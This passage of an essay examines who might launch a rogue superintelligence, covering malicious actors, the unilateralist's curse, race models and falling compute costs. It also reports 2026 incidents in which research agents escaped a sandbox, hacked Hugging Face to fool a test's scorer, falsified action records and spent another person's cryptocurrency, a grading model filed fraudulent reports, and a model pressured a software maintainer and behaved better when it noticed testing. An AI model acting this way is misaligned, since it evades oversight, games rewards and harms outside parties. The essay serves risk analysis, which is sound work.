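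Hendrycks and colleagues say that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population, and count them among the sizable groups who may want to unleash AI to cause harm. The 3% figure is a poor guide to how many people would destroy the world, since very few people with these traits try to kill even one person. It is also 30,000 times Bostrom's figure of one in a million, which is itself a guess. Hendrycks and colleagues also point to apparently stable people who suddenly shoot or bomb as many strangers as they can. These people want mass death, but it is unclear how many would want to kill everyone, including their own families.

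To measure what share of people would end civilization if they could, researchers would need to observe many people with that power, and hardly anyone has ever had it. Counting attacks misses people who wanted to attack but lacked the means, and counting threats includes people who don't mean them. Having the means can also make someone want to use them. The person behind ChaosGPT, for example, may never have thought of trying to destroy humanity until a free program made it easy to ask an AI to do it.

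### Whether they could manage it

People who want mass death would need to be competent, patient and well funded to cause it, and perhaps few are all three. Suppose one person in a million would end civilization if they could, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose also that one in a hundred of them has the skill, one in a hundred the patience and one in a hundred the money. If these traits are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 0.008, so there is probably no such person. But if AI supplies the skill and the patience, the expected number rises to 80.

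These figures are invented, and the traits are probably not independent. Rage and delusion may make people worse at long projects, which would make the dangerous combination even rarer. But education did not keep people out of Aum. Nielsen worries that superintelligence may greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence", and AI could also reduce the need for accomplices. A scientist who helps a cult make weapons might go to the police, but an AI agent doing the same work would not report anyone unless its makers had trained it to.

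The evidence that AI makes attackers more competent is mixed, and most of it concerns biological weapons. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) cites two studies from 2024 that compared plans for a biological attack. People with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more viable plans than people with the internet alone. It also cites 2025 evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that newer models give more help. An attacker would still need laboratory skills and equipment that most people cannot get.

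Someone who wanted to launch a superintelligence would have to build or obtain the system, find enough computers to run it, and give it a goal in plain words. They wouldn't have to understand germs or nerve agents, because the system could work out the attack. AI can help a lot with the planning and programming, so the argument that such people are too incompetent to succeed gets weaker as AI improves. The argument that they lack the money will hold for longer, provided that the hardware stays expensive.

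### Whether there could be fewer of them

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that the membership of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" changes, so researchers can study why people join it and perhaps persuade some members to leave. He proposes that totalitarianism, by which he means both repressive regimes and their ideologies, radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual's members.

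Ćirković's main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, and when she receives a message from an alien civilization, she invites the aliens to invade. The novel makes such a change believable, but it isn't evidence of how often one happens. Aum Shinrikyo 
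arose in a democracy. Ćirković could reply that the cult's own ideology was totalitarian, but a definition that broad makes his claim hard to test.

His policy argument, which doesn't depend on the novel, is that governments that respond to dangerous technology with mass surveillance may drift towards totalitarianism and radicalize more people, which would then seem to justify more surveillance. Policy might also reduce other sources of hatred, such as the loss of livelihoods to AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues expect will make some people want to retaliate.

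The benefit would probably be modest, since Bostrom expected that even halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly. Ćirković thinks that even partial success would give us more time, and that some catastrophes need a minimum number of people working together. The second point is not very reassuring if one person could launch a superintelligence alone.

### Whether alignment research helps

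Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, argues that progress on alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue its makers' or users' goals, could make deliberate catastrophes more likely. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had proposed building AI systems as "language agents", which keep their goals and plans as sentences that people can read. Yum grants that this would make alignment easier, but argues that it would also make it easier to give an AI destructive goals. Yum concludes that more people would then build destructive AI, and that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

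Believing that alignment is easy might be enough to make some people willing to launch a dangerous system. Yum suggests that an organization that wanted AI to help it make bioweapons might hesitate for fear of a disastrous error, but that being able to read the system's plans might reassure it. Mischievous teenagers and drunk people could also give a system terrible goals. Yum doubts that developers could restrict language agents to responsible users, because code leaks and dangerous people can pretend to be responsible. Yum also doesn't expect much from training systems to refuse harmful requests, because people keep finding ways around the refusals.

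Kirk-Giannini's reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that there may be a trade-off but argues that Yum makes the wrong comparison. The alternative to aligned AI is a world in which AI keeps improving without alignment, and many of the harms Yum lists, such as surveillance, would happen in that world too. The list also leaves out the main catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent, in which people lose control of a powerful system. Yum says that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, and gives examples such as a comically mistranslated name. But those examples come from simple systems, and the worry is about advanced ones that competently pursue the wrong goal.

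The dispute is therefore about whether alignment research lowers the chance of an accidental catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of a deliberate one. If it cut the accidental risk from 10% to 2% and raised the deliberate risk from 1% to 4%, the total would fall from about 11% to about 6%, and the research would be worth doing even though it had helped murderers. If the deliberate risk rose by more than the accidental risk fell, it would not be. Neither philosopher offers an estimate, but Kirk-Giannini is right that Yum has to show that the increase is larger than the decrease.

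The increase also depends on what the launcher wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment, because people could not get the system to carry out their plans. That is true of someone who wants to rule or collect a ransom, and of a cult like Aum, whose members expected to survive. But if a misaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone, a person who wants everyone dead could use one before alignment was solved, and solving it would add little to their power. Alignment research would help such a person much more if misaligned systems were mostly harmless.

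Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off is not inevitable, because it depends on whose goals the system has. A system aligned with the interests of everyone would not serve one person against the rest. If it were also superintelligent and had the goal of resisting misuse, it could probably do so. But customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, which means that people can correct their goals. Whoever can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones. Anthropic researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI, in which a model's training feedback comes from an AI instead of people, also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less danger in research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, because this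 doesn't give anyone a new way to choose its goals.

Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power of superintelligence itself, and he objects that alignment research brings that power closer. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. He compares the problem to fire safety, where making safer matches is not enough and people have had to change how they build. In his view, aligned superintelligence is necessary, but companies will pay for alignment anyway because it sells products. He therefore thinks additional effort should go into governance and preventing the spread of dangerous technologies.

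Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that if a single superintelligence ends up dominating the world, its alignment matters most. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be well funded. But companies may not fund the right kind. They have a good reason to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, because customers notice. Customers would find it much harder to notice that a superintelligence was only pretending to share its makers' goals, and a company in a race might not pay to find out.

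## Developers who would launch one through carelessness

A developer can cause a catastrophe without wanting one. A company might believe its superintelligence is safe when it isn't, or suspect it is unsafe and launch it anyway because it fears a rival. In 2026, one leading company's agents also broke out of its test environment, although the company had never decided to launch them.

### The most optimistic developer decides

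*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses Australia's rabbits to illustrate the curse, in which the most optimistic person acts for everyone. In 1859 the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

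In the mathematical version, each of N well-meaning developers estimates the value of a launch. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a developer launches if the estimate is positive. Suppose that the launch would be harmful, and that its true value is one standard deviation (roughly the size of a typical error) below zero. A single developer then launches with a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one of N developers does so is

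1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

which is 58% for five developers and 97% for twenty. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and most of the developers correctly judge that the launch is a bad idea. The group still goes wrong because the highest estimate decides.

The result depends on how bad the launch is compared with the size of the errors. If its true value is two standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one developer launches falls to 11% with five developers and 37% with twenty. The errors could be very large, because developers have to judge beforehand how likely a catastrophe is, and informed people disagree about that enormously. Even a launch that would cause human extinction could therefore look beneficial to some developer. The model also assumes that the errors are independent, but developers read the same research and run similar tests, so they may share their mistakes.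 If they all made exactly the same error, a launch would be no more likely with twenty developers than with one.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could pool their evidence and arguments, although rival companies have reasons to keep theirs secret, and some of the evidence may be dangerous to share. Each developer could also act only if its estimate of a launch's value exceeds a threshold above zero. In one version of the model, that threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two developers and one standard deviation for four. Developers could also let the group or an institution decide, whatever they privately believe. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though people are unlikely to adopt that rule.

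Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic one could block a safe superintelligence. But people can correct that delay later, whereas they may not be able to undo a mistaken launch.

One reply is that rational developers would correct for the curse without any rule. A developer's choice matters only if all the others hold back, and if they do, they have probably seen bad signs. But if everybody reasons this way and nobody ever launches, the others' restraint is no longer evidence of what they have seen, and each developer must again rely on their own judgement. The game-theoretic solution is for each developer to launch only some of the time.

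Suppose fifteen developers each have a safety test that gives the right answer 75% of the time. Safe and unsafe systems are equally likely, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If each developer trusts their own test and the system is unsafe, at least one of them launches it 99% of the time. If they are all perfectly rational, each launches after a good result only about 15% of the time, and the chance that somebody launches an unsafe system drops to 43%. A binding majority vote would cut it to under 2%.

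In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets even benefit from founders who are too optimistic about their own ideas. The curse is most serious where society has no such protection: for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated fields, and with new technologies. Armstrong says future AI fits all three categories. The chemist's reasoning would fail for a superintelligence if nobody could withdraw it after launch.

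Real people do some of what the theory recommends. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In a simulation of such a game on Modeling Commons, a site for sharing models, one of two boxes contains a reward. Each member of a group gets their own clue and decides privately, and the group opens the first box unless at least one member insists on the second.

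Participants in the experiments usually acted too often because they went ahead when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This sometimes stopped them from acting, and it reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

This is mildly encouraging, since only a few companies are likely to be able to launch the first superintelligence, and their leaders know what is at stake. But the people in the experiments shared a goal. A chief executive who expects a rival to launch next month may not feel solely responsible.

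### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what happens when developers do not share a goal. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

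A team gets 1 point if it wins with a safe AI, nothing if there is a disaster, and 1 − e points if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and everyone takes full precautions. At e = 1 they consider another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s points, where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect at most s − Δ points. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can take precautions up to that level, and no further, without losing the race:

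s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ/e is more than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead.

More teams make the race more dangerous, mainly because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. Information also makes it more dangerous, which is more surprising. If skill varies randomly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

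| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. A team that doesn't know its own skill must choose one level of safety for all cases, while a team that knows it is weak will gamble on less safety. Knowing rivals' skill as well can reduce the danger slightly, as it does here at the lower enmity, but it increases the danger when skill varies more widely and so matters more. This weakens the case for AI companies being open about everything, but the result concerns only knowledge of skill and gives no reason to hide safety problems.

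These percentages are too exact to be forecasts. The teams in the model know precisely how much danger they are accepting, whereas no reasonable executive would announce a 60% chance of disaster. Real executives might instead persuade themselves that the danger is small, and under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic of them determines whether a launch happens. The model also assumes that the first team to finish gets all the benefits. If finishing second were nearly as good, teams would have less reason to neglect safety.

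Some politicians talk as if the winner of an AI race takes everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that a race between the United States and China could end with the other side ahead, with a war, or with both countries losing control of AI to a superintelligence. They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, a government that rushes to build superintelligence because it believes it is already in a race could start one.

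Rendall and colleagues also worry about ignorance, which makes teams cautious in the model but could make armed states panic in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, and assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so each country may wrongly think it is falling behind, or think it could win a war.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

Both theories are about developers who decide to launch something. In the worst AI incident of 2026, nobody made that decision.

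OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, isolated computers that are supposed to limit what a model can reach. In spring 2026 it was training several research models that it did not intend to release, including one trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began on 8 May, when an agent with no internet access received a task that required files from the internet. It tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet.

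Staff had several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They cut off the agents' access and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The response leaders had not understood how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

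OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products, to measure what the agents could do at their most capable. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login details that people had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied some private data.

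Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation and traced the breach to its own agents a day later. It admitted responsibility on 21 July, almost eight weeks after the agents first accessed the internet without authorization. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

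Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

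The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the test's scoring program. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the program to check how they had got their answers. They were not after the answers themselves, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

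METR also found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorized. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board joined in anyway. At least 7% of the agents in the sample falsified part of the record of their actions, although every case the investigators saw was a small trial.

The METR report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the company let it happen. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, and the investigation did not cover the quality of its safeguards or of its own response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR said that it had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text noted. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents that were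 often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of AI.

OpenAI's investigation identified four kinds of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident: the agents cheated to earn rewards, communicated without authorization, adopted goals from one another and rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating. In one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI thinks that the rewards may have encouraged the later break-ins. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the agent anyway, and training then makes the cheating more likely.

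Whether OpenAI was careless depends partly on what it could have foreseen. The agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and very few people had planned for hundreds of agents working together. But running hacking tests on a very persistent model with its safeguards off called for strong isolation. Scientific American quoted two outside experts, Saxe and Casper, who thought the isolation had been weak. Saxe said OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off entirely from the outside world, though he did not know the details of the setup. The decisions to let testing continue on 27 June and 7 July are harder to excuse, because by then staff had evidence that agents were misusing the system.

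OpenAI had not meant to let these agents act freely in the outside world, but they found a way to do so. They were far from superintelligent, and the disclosed damage was limited. If a laboratory trained a superintelligence in the same way, the danger could arise during a routine test, before anyone had estimated the value of launching it or voted on whether to do so.

### Other incidents of 2026

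Hugging Face was one of several targets. Starting in mid-May, agents reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI had known for weeks and said nothing, and later explained that the case was similar to ones it had already disclosed. Agents also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, according to Fortune (2026). By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026), though a notification doesn't mean that an agent broke in or did any damage.

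Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages released to the country's parliament. On 19 June an OpenAI agent doing ordinary research on medical spending tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after going back over billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, by email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff opened the message about a day and a half later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

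OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, also said that it was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Twelve weeks would have given an agent plenty of time to copy itself or prepare further attacks.

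By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 such cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and came to light months later. In one, an agent found access to somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether this was ethical and then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring by then, but part of that monitoring depends on AI systems that may have the same faults as the agents they monitor.

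CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* mentions that Anthropic also reported comparable breaches. In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm. It had left internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off.

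When the institute reran the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test, the model attacked no less often. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave outside a test. Anthropic called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute exists to make AI safer, and it still exposed a stranger to an attack by a system it was testing, so being careful in general is evidently not enough when a particular test contains a mistake.

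### Laboratories or amateurs

The developers most likely to launch a rogue superintelligence through carelessness are probably the leading laboratories, at least at first, because they will have the strongest systems before anyone else does. They also run these systems in enormous numbers, often with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's July test involved tens of thousands of agents. The hobbyist with a home computer, whom people often imagine as the reckless actor, could hardly have paid for that.

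Amateurs do take risks, as the user behind ChaosGPT did, but it is hard to say how common this is. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases as of June 2026 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and it relies mostly on public reports. Large companies keep logs they can search, and hobbyists probably do this much less often. The lack of documented accidents among amateurs is therefore only weak evidence that they are careful.

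The balance could also change quickly. Suppose five laboratories could launch a superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance per year of launching a rogue one. The expected number of rogue launches is then 0.05 a year. If 10,000 amateurs later gain the same ability, and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, they add another 0.1, twice the laboratories' total. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the laboratories could be the main danger for the first few years and the amateurs afterwards. OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face.

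The dangers from laboratories and amateurs are also connected, because a laboratory's decisions about publishing and protecting its models largely determine what amateurs can run. A laboratory that finds and explains a failure can help others avoid it, whereas an amateur might never notice the failure.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". It locked away the main model's weights, delayed some of its largest training runs, and blocked models from using the live internet during training and tests. It also extended its monitoring to all tests and all reinforcement learning. The company says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, some of its most dangerous systems had weaker safeguards than its public products.

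OpenAI has also become more open, though partly under pressure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. But companies that disclose voluntarily can decide what counts, as OpenAI did with the German wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not have covered these events. Companies also have a reason to say less, because every disclosure brings bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids. METR stood by its report's conclusions but admitted that it had kept this in mind while drafting them, because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in.

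Anthropic has gone further and slowed its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

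The training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities only briefly. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models the effect and gives a median estimate of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals have not agreed to stop.

That estimate covers only the postponement. Six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's next model considerably safer, even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's delay might also persuade other companies that they can wait, which would be like reducing enmity in the race model. But if the others keep going, the race model predicts that a company with a short lead will lose it by being careful, and the first superintelligence would then come from a developer that had not waited.

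## Building one: the computing power and knowledge needed, and how far control of chips would hold

Anyone who wants to launch a superintelligence has to build one or get hold of somebody else's. In 2026 only a few very rich companies can build AI systems near the frontier, and inspectors could watch them all if the number stayed that small. How long it stays small depends on how fast the cost of matching any given system falls, and that cost is falling every year.

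### What a frontier model takes in 2026

The main requirement is a huge number of specialized chips. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre. It has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million of the H100 chips that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. The largest data centres draw almost a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a gigawatt site takes about two years to build.

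Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That sum covers much more than one model, including the computers that serve customers. A single training run is far cheaper. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates to put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates spread the price of the chips over their working lives, so a newcomer who had to buy them would need much more up front.

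The final run is also only part of the work. Developers try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases the finding in its title on evidence that emerged when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares. An imitator who knew which experiments had worked could skip most of this experimentation, which is one reason companies guard their results.

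Companies also need skilled staff and a great deal of text. OpenAI employs thousands of people, though many work on products rather than research. In 2019 it trained GPT-2 mostly on about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Frontier models now need far more text, some of it written by other AI systems.

We can't tell from these figures how much computing power a superintelligence would need. It might take a hundred times more than today's best models, or a new idea might make it possible with very little.

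### How fast the cost falls

Suppose that training a certain system costs C today. Each year a dollar buys h times as much computing, and better methods let developers get the same result with a times less of it. After t years the cost is

C / (ha)^t

and the time until it falls to some budget B is

t = ln(C/B) / ln(ha)

If a system costs $10 billion and a group has $10 million, the cost must fall 1,000-fold before the group can afford it. If h is 1.4 and a is 3, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year and the group has to wait about 4.8 years. If a is 10, the wait is about 2.6 years.

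The hardware rate is fairly well known. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, so h is about 1.49. It hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

Estimates of a, the rate at which methods improve, run from 1.6 to 60.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets 1.6 by holding the training data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. Those gains may be the larger part of the total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six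 years, or 1.9-fold a year.

Several estimates of yearly algorithmic progress are close to 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about 3-fold of that to better algorithms. That is the price of using a model, and training costs may fall at a different rate. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this finding alongside an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), and a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive.

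Other estimates are higher. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with record-low compute. Its headline number is a weighted average, and the author chose the weights by judgement.

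The table shows what these rates would mean for a $10 billion system, with h at 1.49.

| Yearly gain from better methods (a) | Source of the rate | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, upper part of the range | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 60 | MIRI | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Thousands of companies and many individuals could spend $10 million, and millions of people could spend $100,000, the price of an expensive car.

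The higher rates are probably closer to what a small group would experience, because a group that is catching up could use better data as soon as somebody published it and train on the answers of stronger models. But some improvements help only those with a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for tiny training runs of 10^18 calculations, efficiency has doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8. Nearly all of that gain came from switching to the transformer, the design Google researchers introduced in 2017 and today's language models use. Patel and Han similarly think that better models mattered mainly because they let developers use more compute without training breaking down.

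That is reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about a group with $10 million. A reader commenting on LessWrong on the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 calculations cost about $200,000. At that price, $10 million buys over 10^25, about ten million times more than the tiny runs used. A group with that budget would benefit from most improvements that need scale.

All these rates could also change. Patel and Han point out that progress would slow if developers ran out of good text and artificial text proved a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

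### Whether the largest developers stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford any given capability. The performance effect is that everyone's money goes further, so the largest developers can build something better. Because of the performance effect, the largest developers tend to reach each new capability first.

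The lead can even grow. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year. If that continues while a small group's budget stays at $10 million, then with h at 1.49 and a at 3, each further year of frontier progress adds about ten months to the time the group needs to catch up.

If Pilz and colleagues are right, the large developers will meet any dangerous capability years before a cult or a lone programmer does, giving them time to study it, warn governments and help build defences. But they would have to use that time well. Even if a large developer had a more capable system, a superintelligence able to kill everyone could still do so unless that system stopped it. The large developers might also launch the first rogue system themselves.

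Steve Byrnes, who argued with Nielsen about alignment, doesn't think superintelligence will require giant data centres. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never become superintelligent, however much compute developers use. He expects somebody to discover another, much more efficient type of algorithm. His evidence is the human brain, whose design is simple enough to fit in our genome, yet allowed people to learn to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to that design. He guesses that training an AI of this type to human level would take about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world would then be able to train a superintelligence from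 scratch. If each had even the 1 in 10,000 yearly launch probability from the earlier example, we should expect at least one rogue launch a year.

The brain is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but weaker evidence that people will find one soon or that it will run well on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes calls his hardware figure a guess. He thinks such AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

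One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would already have found it, because it would make them so much money. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite its million-dollar prize. Alpöge has now proved it with the help of Claude. This counts against Byrnes's prediction that language models would be just another research tool, like a search engine, but it makes his main worry more pressing. If AI can find a proof that generations of mathematicians missed, it might also find the algorithm he fears, perhaps well before the end of his 5-to-25-year range.

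A reader in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* made a better objection, arguing that before anyone has an efficient version of a new algorithm, someone will run an inefficient version on an enormous cluster, where it first becomes useful. The reader expected a big developer to automate large parts of AI research in this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Game-playing AI offers some support. The reader estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled Go player's level to far above the best humans, so compute mattered a lot over that range.

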